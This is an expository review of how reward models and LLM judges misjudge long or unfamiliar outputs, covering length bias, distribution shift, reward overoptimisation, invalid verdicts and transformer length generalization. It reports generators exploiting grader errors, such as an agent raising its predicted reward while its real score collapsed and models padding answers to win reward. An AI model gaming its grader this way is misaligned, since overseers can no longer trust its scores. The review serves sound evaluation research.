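# How reward models and LLM judges fail on outputs longer than, or unlike, their training data

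## How reward models and LLM judges score an output

A reward model is a language model that developers train to estimate how good another model's output is. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that someone prompts to grade, compare or rank outputs without specially training it to do so. Both are graders, and the model whose outputs they grade is the generator. Developers use graders because human assessment is slow and expensive. A grader's judgments guide changes to the generator during training and become the published score in evaluation.

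Researchers have tested most graders on answers of a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). Language models now also produce reasoning traces (long written reasoning before an answer, with false starts and corrections), research reports of ten thousand tokens, and agent transcripts (records of a system's actions, tool calls and observations during a task). Good results on short answers do not show that a grader works on any of these.

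### Four kinds of grader

A classifier reward model reads a prompt and one finished output in a single pass and returns a number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard construction: developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal representation of the last token into a score. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person, or sometimes another model, preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to preferences:

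P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The formula assumes that each answer has a positive strength and wins with a probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as e^r gives the sigmoid. With equal scores, each answer has a 50% chance of winning; a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Developers fit the model by maximum likelihood, adjusting its weights to minimise −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. A pair ordered correctly by three points adds about 0.05 to this loss, while one ordered wrongly by three points adds about 3.05, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model gets badly wrong.

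The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so a score of 4.2 has no meaning on its own. The loss also doesn't depend on why one answer was preferred to another. If preferred answers in the training data tend to be both accurate and long, a model can reduce its loss by rewarding either property.

For mathematics and code, developers can train a reward model on correctness instead of preference. This outcome reward model typically predicts at each token how likely the solution is to end in a right answer, and the user averages these predictions or takes the lowest to score the solution. Because the training label depends only on the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still counts as correct.

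A process reward model (PRM) reads a problem and a solution divided into steps, and scores each step, usually by predicting whether it is correct, neutral or wrong given everything before it. The labels come from human annotators or, more cheaply, from sampling, in which a generator completes the solution many times from a given step and developers count how often it reaches the right answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, warn that the two methods can measure different things. Annotators judge whether the steps so far are correct, whereas sampling estimates the chance of eventual success, and a random completion can reach the right answer by an invalid route. Pan and colleagues also note that PRMs generally find step boundaries by fixed markers such as "Step 1", although what counts as a single step is often ambiguous. To rank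 whole solutions, a user has to combine the step scores, for instance by taking their mean or minimum. This choice affects how scores change with length, because a minimum can only stay level or fall as a solution gains steps.

A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. It may score a single output or pick the best of several. Some designs skip the written critique and score an output by the probability that the model assigns to a word such as "yes". According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), developers first relied on prompting, then on fine-tuning, and more recently on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

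An LLM judge also writes text, and Pan and colleagues put it in the same family, but nobody has trained it specifically to grade, so it relies on the prompt for instructions. The prompt in MT-Bench, an early test of chat models, instructs the judge to compare two answers, ignore their order and length, and end with a code for the winner or a tie. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case. The judge reads the original request, a judging protocol and one or more outputs, sometimes with a rubric (a list of criteria) or a reference answer. It returns a score for one output, a preference between two, or a ranking of several, with or without an explanation.

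*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use reward models to pick the answers on which to fine-tune a generator, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where an optimiser shifts the generator towards outputs that score well. Once the generator is trained, a reward model can choose the best of its N answers to a prompt. PRMs are used mostly for this selection and for search, where they cut off weak branches of a solution before the generator completes them. The survey cites DeepSeek's finding that the computation PRMs needed in large-scale reinforcement learning outweighed their benefit. LLM judges are common in evaluation, and developers also use them to label preference data. Choosing the best of N answers requires only a correct ordering, while reporting how often an agent succeeds requires a correct yes or no on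 each attempt.

### Short tests, long outputs

Chen and colleagues counted the tokens in the outputs of seven established benchmarks for graders and compared them with their own benchmark, LongJudgeBench.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Mean output length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| RPR | preferences that depend on context | 94 |
| LLMBar | resistance to deceptive errors in following instructions | 106 |
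| PreferenceBench | comparison of pairs by stated criteria | 177 |
| MT-Bench | agreement with people on multi-turn questions | 194 |
| RewardBench | choice between a better and a worse answer | 195 |
| RewardBench 2 | harder successor to RewardBench | 312 |
| JudgeBench | correctness in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | 446 |
| LongJudgeBench | reports, surveys, creative writing, long analyses | 9,250 |

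The mean output in LongJudgeBench is about 48 times as long as in MT-Bench and 21 times as long as in JudgeBench. Its creative pieces average about 3,500 tokens and its scientific surveys almost 29,000. Answers in *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) are of intermediate length, averaging 3,208 tokens for the better answers and 2,741 for the worse. These are the lengths of test sets, and companies may well have trained private graders on longer material. But because the outputs in MT-Bench and JudgeBench are so much shorter, accuracy scores on those benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a grader judges long outputs.

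Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or calibrated a grader and the inputs it now grades. It can arise even when the task stays the same. Pan and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning keeps changing the generator, so its outputs move away from the texts the reward model was trained on, and the reward model must extrapolate. Researchers have not settled which kind of grader extrapolates better. Pan and colleagues report that generative models generalize to unfamiliar data more robustly than classifiers, but Huang and colleagues trained both kinds on the same data and found classifiers less sensitive to the length of their training examples.

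A long output is different from a long context. The context is everything the grader reads, including the prompt and any source documents, and the output is the part it grades. A two-sentence answer about a 200-page contract is a short output with a long context, and the grader's main difficulty is finding the clauses that bear on the answer. A 10,000-token report written in response to a one-line question is a long output. Errors may be anywhere in the report, and sections that are each sound may contradict one another.

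Length also has to be distinguished from structure. A reasoning trace that ends in a correct answer may contain several wrong statements that the generator later withdrew, so a grader that penalises every false statement will mark down good work, whatever the trace's length. An agent transcript mixes the generator's own text with error messages and web pages. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about reports, where a judge has to assess organisation, consistency between sections, and coverage of several subtopics, which rarely come up in a 200-token answer. So if a grader is less accurate on research reports than on chat answers, length is not necessarily the cause. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter has to vary it while keeping the type of output and the type of error fixed.

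### Accuracy, chance and other measures

Researchers test a grader by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which come from experts, software tests, or checking a final answer against a known solution. Some benchmarks use labels from other language models. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to label everything except their reasoning problems. Chen and colleagues object that such labels risk circularity, because the test may reward a grader for sharing the labelling models' biases. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) raises the same concern about training and evaluating a generator with the same family of judges. It recommends using a separate judge, human labels or a verifiable measure for the final test.

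Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference labels. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. Chance is 50% for a choice between two outputs and 25% for best-of-4, where the grader must put the best answer above all three others. A score of 45% is therefore below chance on pairs but well above it on best-of-4. Long-form RewardBench uses best-of-4 for four of its five subsets and pairs for the reasoning subset, so the chance level for its overall score is between 25% and 50%. Chen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both count a tie as an error when the reference label is a win for one output. A judge that gives whole-number marks often gives two answers the same mark, so it can fall below chance through ties alone.

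When a grader accepts or rejects single outputs, its accuracy depends on the mix of good and bad outputs. If 70 of 100 attempts failed, a grader that rejects everything is 70% accurate but useless. Sensitivity, the share of successes that the grader accepts, and specificity, the share of failures that it rejects, avoid this problem. If a grader accepts 27 of the 30 successes and 14 of the 70 failures, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 80%. It accepts 41 of the 100 attempts, so the measured success rate is 41% when the true rate is 30%.

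If both error rates are known, a standard correction removes that distortion: (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1), here 0.21 / 0.70, which gives 30% again. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows why this correction is fragile under distribution shift. The paper defines sensitivity and specificity as functions of the transcript's properties, such as its length or number of tool calls, so an average measured on one agent's transcripts may not hold for another's. Suppose a second agent also succeeds 30% of the time but produces longer transcripts, on which the judge's sensitivity is only 60%. The judge reports 32%, and the correction, still using the old 90%, gives 17%. The evaluator would rank the second agent far below the first, although both succeed equally often.

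Tests of PRMs often use F1 because wrong steps are usually rare. If a 100-step solution has three errors, a PRM that approves every step judges 97% of them correctly but finds none of the errors. Its F1 is zero. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong and recall is the share of wrong steps that the PRM flags. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* treats detecting faulty steps and recognizing correct final answers as separate properties, so a PRM needs a test of each.

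### Bias, lost discrimination and invalid verdicts

A grader can score low on a benchmark for several reasons, which call for different repairs. One is bias, a systematic preference for a feature that has nothing to do with quality. Researchers have repeatedly measured length bias, the tendency to score longer outputs higher, or lower, than shorter ones of equal quality. Position bias is a preference for whichever answer comes first, or last, in the prompt. Experimenters detect a bias by changing only the irrelevant feature. Chen and colleagues, for example, show the grader each pair of answers in both orders and average the results. A biased grader may still recognise quality when the feature is held equal, so controlling for the feature can restore much of the grader's accuracy. Bias can also raise a benchmark score. The better answers in Long-form RewardBench are longer on average, so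 favouring length would raise a grader's score, though Huang and colleagues reply that the extra detail in long-form writing is often a real merit.

Loss of discrimination is a different problem, in which the grader can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones. Its scores for the two overlap, and its accuracy drifts towards chance. There is no single feature to correct for, and asking the grader again doesn't always help. Ameur and colleagues show that a majority vote over independent verdicts raises accuracy if the judge is right more than half the time on a given type of transcript, and lowers it if the judge is right less than half the time.

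An invalid verdict is a reply that contains no usable judgment. The input may have exceeded the judge's context window (the most text it can take in at once), the judge may have refused on safety grounds, or it may have answered in a format the evaluation software couldn't read. Classifier reward models mostly avoid the last two problems because they return a number for any text that fits in their context window. Chen and colleagues count invalid verdicts as incorrect. This is reasonable when deciding whether to deploy a judge, but it can hide the judge's ability. Suppose a judge comparing pairs returns a valid verdict 40% of the time, and 75% of its valid verdicts are right. Its reported accuracy is 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%, well below the chance level of 50%, although it can evidently tell better answers from worse. A judge with the same accuracy but no invalid verdicts would instead prefer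 the worse answer most of the time.

Real results can be just as ambiguous. Huang and colleagues tested Skywork-Critic, a small generative reward model that its developers had fine-tuned for judging, on best-of-4 selection. It scored 25.1%, about chance, and 68.8% of its replies were invalid. If invalid replies were counted as errors, the valid ones were right about 80% of the time. If each invalid reply was instead replaced with a random pick, the valid ones were no better than guessing. Readers therefore need to know the rate of invalid replies and how they were scored, as well as the accuracy. Even accuracy on the valid replies may overstate a grader's ability, because the longest inputs are the ones that overflow a context window, leaving verdicts on shorter and possibly easier cases.

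## Early warnings and length bias, 2018–2024

Researchers worried about unfamiliar outputs before chat models existed. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training agents on rewards from a model that learns a user's intentions from feedback, and listed the problems they expected as tasks grew harder. One was that machine-learning models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs like their training data. But a reward model must be accurate on states the agent has never visited, because otherwise it can't encourage good behaviour or discourage bad behaviour that the agent hasn't tried. Leike and colleagues considered the problem worse for the reward model than for the agent, since developers can sometimes repair an agent by further training if the reward model is still sound.

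Leike and colleagues used a 2018 Atari experiment to illustrate how an agent can exploit a reward model's errors. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's predicted reward kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues recommended collecting feedback throughout training, so that the user could correct the reward model's errors as the agent began to exploit them. They had no principled solution for distribution shift in general, but suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and passing them to a person, or widening the training data.

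Leike and colleagues already recognised in the paper that long outputs are hard for people to grade. To train an agent to write fantasy novels, a user would have to read and assess each novel, so they proposed assistant models that would summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters' development.

### Choosing outputs by a fallible score

Four years later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly this kind of exploitation sets in for language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then used the proxies for best-of-N selection and looked up the gold score of each chosen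 answer. The average gain over an unselected answer followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection shifts the answers from the generator's original distribution. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and selecting harder than that makes the chosen answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

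With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-16 selection gains 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 147 answers and slips to 0.95 with 1,000. With 60,000 answers, about 400 times as many as at the peak, the gain falls by about a third to 0.66, even though the proxy's score for the winning answer is still rising.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to distribution shift. As selection gets stronger, the chosen answers look less like the proxy's training data, and the proxy's scores diverge from the gold scores. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. Gao and colleagues had also seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Random error alone doesn't explain the decline. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally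 distributed noise, selection would favour some answers that scored well by luck, but the expected gold score would still rise with the proxy's.

The gold model in this experiment is itself a reward model, so if it overvalues length, extra length is counted as quality in the results. The formula also describes movement away from one generator's usual answers to one kind of prompt, so it doesn't predict what happens when the same grader scores research reports instead of chat answers.

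*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly on length, as did models that training kept closer to their starting point. A length correction in the training objective did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

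The second extension concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once data is the limit, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 11%. This result applies to adding more data of the same kind and doesn't cover different data, such as comparisons of much longer answers.

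### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

Whereas Gao and colleagues inferred distribution shift from a falling curve, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) created it deliberately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a small classifier reward model, built on the DeBERTa language model, that chooses the better of two summaries of an English text. They translated the source text, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

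| Source text (prompt) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error measures the gap between a grader's confidence and its accuracy. Confidence here is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the grader's choice. If a grader is 80% confident on a group of pairs, it should be right on 80% of them. LeVine and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten bands of confidence and averaged the gap in each band, giving more weight to bands with more pairs.

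Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the source text lowered it by only 2.0. Unfamiliar summaries also made the model overconfident. In a second test, LeVine and colleagues varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. When they changed a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they changed many, confidence fell too, and the model became better calibrated than it was on the originals. In this test, the model's confidence was therefore most misleading on summaries that were only somewhat unfamiliar.

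LeVine and colleagues don't claim that scrambled words represent any real shift, and they note that heavy scrambling may invalidate the original label. They tested one small model, and none of their experiments varied length deliberately. Their comparison is still useful because the model was more sensitive to changes in responses than in prompts, and a new generator or type of report changes the responses.

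They also tried detecting unfamiliar text, as Leike and colleagues had suggested. Their detector computes −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B)) from the grader's scores for two summaries. Lower scores give a higher result, which the detector treats as a sign of unfamiliar text. Given one translated and one original pair of summaries, it ranked the translated pair as less familiar about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Length bias could defeat such a detector, because if a grader inflates the scores of long outputs, they will look familiar however little they resemble its training data.

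### How much of the reward was length

From 2020 on, several groups reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model supplies the reward, made generators' answers longer. Most treated this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of RLHF's improvement came from the extra length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on WebGPT (questions with human preferences), Stack (technical questions with labels from users' votes) and RLCD (conversations with synthetic preferences).

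"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" (2023) separated the effect of length on reward from other effects. It sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide, compared the reward before and after training within each group, and averaged the differences across groups. It also repeated the training with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length.

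| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, before → after (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among answers of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

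On WebGPT, almost all the gain in reward came from longer outputs. Stack had the largest share of gain unrelated to length, probably in part because its answers were already near the maximum length when training began. On all three datasets, the length-only reward produced win rates within two points of those from the learned reward.

Language models imitating human annotators produced these win rates, and such judges may themselves favour long answers. Singhal and colleagues partly checked for this by sampling eight answers from the starting model and submitting the longest, which won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training, so length alone did not determine the judges' choices. They suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented repetitive padding, so the generator had to reach its target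 length with more descriptive text.

The bias came mainly from the reward models, because training turned a mild imbalance in the preference data into a strong preference for length. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs, but among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the pairs from which the models learned most. The models never became confident either way on most pairs, and the pairs on which they did mostly followed the rule that longer is better.

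Balancing the training data by length gave mixed results. On Stack, it removed the correlation between length and reward, but accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. A generator trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than before RLHF and beat the standard version in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, most of the correlation remained. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, evidently because the reward model had learned little besides length.

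### Carrying the slope to long outputs

All these answers were short, and a small preference for length might matter much more on long ones. Suppose, for example, that a reward model's score is the answer's quality plus 0.002 per token, and that answer A is worse than answer B by 0.5 but 400 tokens longer. The extra length adds 0.8, so A leads by 0.3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that lead gives A only a 57% chance of being preferred, but best-of-N selection would choose A over B every time because it takes the highest score, however small the lead.

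If A were 8,500 tokens longer, slightly less than the gap between the average outputs of JudgeBench and LongJudgeBench, the same slope would add 17 points. A three-point lead already means 95% confidence, so no plausible difference in quality could make up for 17 points, and the grader would be ranking outputs by length.

The slope in this example is not extreme. Singhal and colleagues report that on WebGPT, the average reward rose from −0.45 to 0.25 while answers grew by 130 tokens, a gain of about 0.005 per token. They attribute nearly all of that gain to length.

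But real graders may not extrapolate in a straight line. A classifier reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the text, and many language models rescale this representation to a roughly fixed size before the final layer, which limits how high the score can go. The training data constrain the score only at the lengths they contain. Beyond those lengths, the score could level off or fall, for instance because a very long answer resembles the rambling answers that annotators rejected. The training loss doesn't push the slope to continue either, because it almost vanishes once the preferred answer scores several points above the rejected one. The 17-point figure assumes a straight line, and finding out what a particular grader does requires testing it on long outputs.

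### Correcting a leaderboard for length

LLM judges also favored longer answers in public evaluations. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model had a win rate of 22.9% against its own standard answers when it was asked to be concise, and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed.

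Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of equal length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = sigmoid(model term + φ · tanh(length difference / s) + instruction term)

The model term measures the model's quality relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for differences in instruction difficulty. In the middle term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is the fitted strength of the judge's preference for length. Setting the length difference to zero removes that term, and averaging the resulting predictions over all instructions gives the corrected win rate.

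The tanh function levels off, so a length difference of two standard deviations already produces 96% of the largest possible effect. Dubois and colleagues chose it for chat answers, where they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. The invented example assumes a straight line instead.

The correction narrowed the range of the baseline's win rate from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%, but it helped less with some other models. The win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 ranged from 9.4% to 23.2% before correction and from 21.6% to 33.8% after it, a spread almost as wide in percentage points. Some of the remaining difference may be a real difference in quality, because a model told to be concise can also leave out useful content. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after correction. That improvement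 is based on 38 models and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Dubois and colleagues also acknowledge that Arena voters may have biases of their own.

The method adjusts a model's average without regrading individual answers, so it can't directly fix best-of-N selection or a training reward. It also works only if length differences vary across instructions. If one system always writes 9,000 tokens and the baseline always writes 700, the tanh term is practically constant, and the regression can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the system.

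### When a preference for length is an error

A correlation between length and score is not by itself evidence of a grading error. Longer answers are often better, since they may cover more of a question, explain their steps or give examples, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for length may be legitimate. Even a perfect grader's scores would correlate with length wherever the better answers were longer.

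A content-controlled test avoids this by varying length while holding the relevant content fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, built one from school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), then expanded the correct solution to about 477 words. Each of five reward models compared the incorrect solution first with the short correct one and then with the long correct one. Both correct solutions reach the same answer, so a grader that judges correctness should be equally accurate in both comparisons.

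All five reward models showed a length bias. The oldest, the DeBERTa model that LeVine and colleagues had tested in 2023, did no better than chance when the correct solution was short but usually chose it when it was long. Several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. One of their examples of overcorrection, a Skywork model built on Llama, still gave higher scores to longer answers on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27, so that correlation alone would have suggested a bias toward long answers.

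How a grader should treat padding is still debatable. Some penalty for wordiness is defensible, since readers may reasonably prefer the shorter of two correct answers. Fein and colleagues accept some sensitivity to wordiness, but hold that wordiness alone must not lead a grader to prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. The same standard could apply to an agent run padded with needless steps.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used content control to test and repair a reward model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in about 50,000 pairs at other lengths without changing their meaning. In each original pair, the preferred answer was the longer one. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of the rewrites reversed the reward model's choice. By that measure, 47.4% of the pairs were biased, but this is not an estimate for preference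 data in general because they had selected pairs where length bias was likely. They then retrained the reward model on rewrites that had reversed its choice, together with pairs of equal length in which one answer had worse content.

Retraining raised the grader's accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3% on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. Since chance is 50%, this shows that retraining removed the preference for length, but not that the grader could recognise the better answer. The retrained grader averaged 50.6% on the original RewardBench, which also consists of pairs. Generators trained with the two graders provide better evidence. The one trained with the retrained grader wrote answers about half as long and had a higher AlpacaEval win rate without length correction, at 32.6% against 28.5%. A judge that favours length would have favoured the other generator,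 so the retrained grader must have been rewarding something useful.

Fein and colleagues tried a repair that requires no retraining. They recorded the reward model's internal representation of the last token for many long and short correct solutions, and subtracted the average for the short ones from the average for the long ones. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction p in the model's internal space that tracks wordiness. For each new answer with representation h, they removed the part of h that lies along p:

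h′ = h − (p · h)p

If the final layer computes the score as w · h, where w is its list of weights and h is its input, the new score is w · h − (p · h)(w · p). The subtracted term is the contribution of the wordiness direction, p. Subtracting it lowers the scores of wordy answers if the grader rewards wordiness (w · p is positive) and raises them if the grader penalises it (w · p is negative), so the same method can correct both the old bias and the overcorrection.

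It narrowed the gap between short and long correct solutions, and on RewardBench 2 it cut the DeBERTa model's correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe this as no meaningful loss, but their test allowed a drop of up to five points, which is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

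They also had the graders choose the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems. Removing the direction cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so most of the wrong choices must have had some other cause. For best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, the researchers built new probes from AlpacaEval answers, because the source of the examples affected how well the correction worked. The correction then raised the win rate for four of the five graders. Applying the method to research reports would probably require long and short reports with the same content, which are much harder to produce than two versions of a school mathematics solution.

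## Why a checker trained on short inputs can fail on long ones

A grader with no preference for length may still be worse at telling good outputs from bad ones when the outputs are long. There are several possible reasons, and most of the evidence for them comes from general research on transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current graders. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token collect information from other tokens, and then a small feedforward network processes each token separately. Length generalization is a model's ability to handle inputs longer than those in its training data.

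### Rules that work only at training lengths

A model can learn a rule that gives the right answer on every short input and the wrong one on longer inputs. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A person can read from left to right and switch between "even" and "odd" at each 1, which works at any length. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single transformer layer can instead use attention to count all the 1s at once, then use its feedforward network to convert the count into "even" or "odd". In this construction, the feedforward network has to memorise the answer for each count, so it may give any answer for a count that never occurred in training.

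Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on random strings of 100 symbols. On each of 19 tasks that involve tracking a changing state, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate on new strings of the same length. On parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even), accuracy fell when they changed the proportion of ones, and it dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. A model that had memorised the answer for each count of ones would fail this way, because longer strings often have counts it never saw in training. A random string of 100 bits has 50 ones on average, and a million such strings will rarely include one with more than 75. A random string of 200 bits has more than 75 ones over 99.9% of the time.

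*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found the same weakness in pretrained language models fine-tuned on parity. Models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, trained on strings of 10 to 21 bits, all failed in much the same way on strings of up to 40 bits. In another experiment, every string had 30 bits, and the training strings contained 10 to 20 ones. The model was perfect within that range and no better than chance outside it. Since all the strings were the same length, the unfamiliar counts of ones must have caused the failure.

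In another task, the models had to work out the final value of a variable in a short program. They handled programs with more lines than any in training, provided the longest chain of dependent lines was no longer than in training. If graders behave similarly, a long report made up of independent facts could be easier to check than a much shorter proof in which every line relies on the previous one. Nobody has shown that graders use such shortcuts.

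### Which rules extend to longer inputs

A transformer can check whether brackets match by counting them. Closing brackets must never outnumber opening ones at any point, and the totals must be equal at the end. Both comparisons work the same way for 10 brackets and for 10,000. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that an idealised learner will eventually generalize on such tasks. The learner is given the correct output for every input up to half the maximum length, and picks roughly the simplest transformer that reproduces all those outputs. It will eventually generalize if a transformer with restricted use of positions can express the rule at all lengths.

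Parity, adding long numbers, and copying arbitrary text all fall outside this class. So does deciding whether the last symbol other than filler was a "b", although this sounds trivial. A grader has a similar task when it must determine whether the generator last asserted or withdrew a claim in a reasoning trace, however much text follows.

Huang, Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 17 simple formal languages. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The models generalized on the 13 languages that the theory covers and failed on the other four. But the proof assumes an ideal learner, and ordinary training can do worse. Liu and colleagues saw accuracy fall on longer strings in their own bracket-matching task.

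The theorem also leaves open how long the training inputs must be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives the first bounds on this length, for networks of one and two layers. For any long input, the proof constructs a short one on which the network's internal computations are almost the same. A network that is right on all short inputs must then be nearly right on the long one. The required training length grows with the size of the network's weights and with the accuracy demanded. In the one-layer case, halving the tolerated error quadruples one of the two terms in the bound.

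Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that for transformers with two or more layers, no algorithm can take the size of a rule and compute a training length that is always sufficient. If the transformer rounds its numbers to a fixed precision, as real hardware does, a length exponential in the size of the rule is enough, and some rules need that much. These are worst cases, so a particular rule may need far less. Yang and colleagues assume that the learner sees every string up to the training length, which is more than any real training set provides.

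Two papers from October 2026 are more directly relevant to training a grader. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) finds that adding longer training strings can be exponentially more efficient than adding more short ones. This fits Aouad and colleagues' finding that further comparisons of the same kind add little. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports that continued training on inputs of a fixed length eventually makes transformers worse on longer ones. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, performance on long inputs peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, substantially reduced the problem. Neither result comes from preference data, but they suggest that a few long comparisons may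 help a grader more than extra training on short ones.

### Unseen positions

Transformers learn about word order from positional encodings, which represent each token's place in the text or its distance from other tokens. If a position or distance never occurs in training, the model may have no useful parameters for it.

Anil and colleagues tested this explanation on models they had trained to write out parity step by step. They added dummy tokens so that every example had the same number of tokens and the bit needed for each step was always the same distance away. This helped, but the models still made many errors on longer problems. Liu and colleagues instead shifted the training strings to random positions, so that training covered every position used in the test. This also helped only partly. Unseen positions therefore explain only some of the failures in these experiments.

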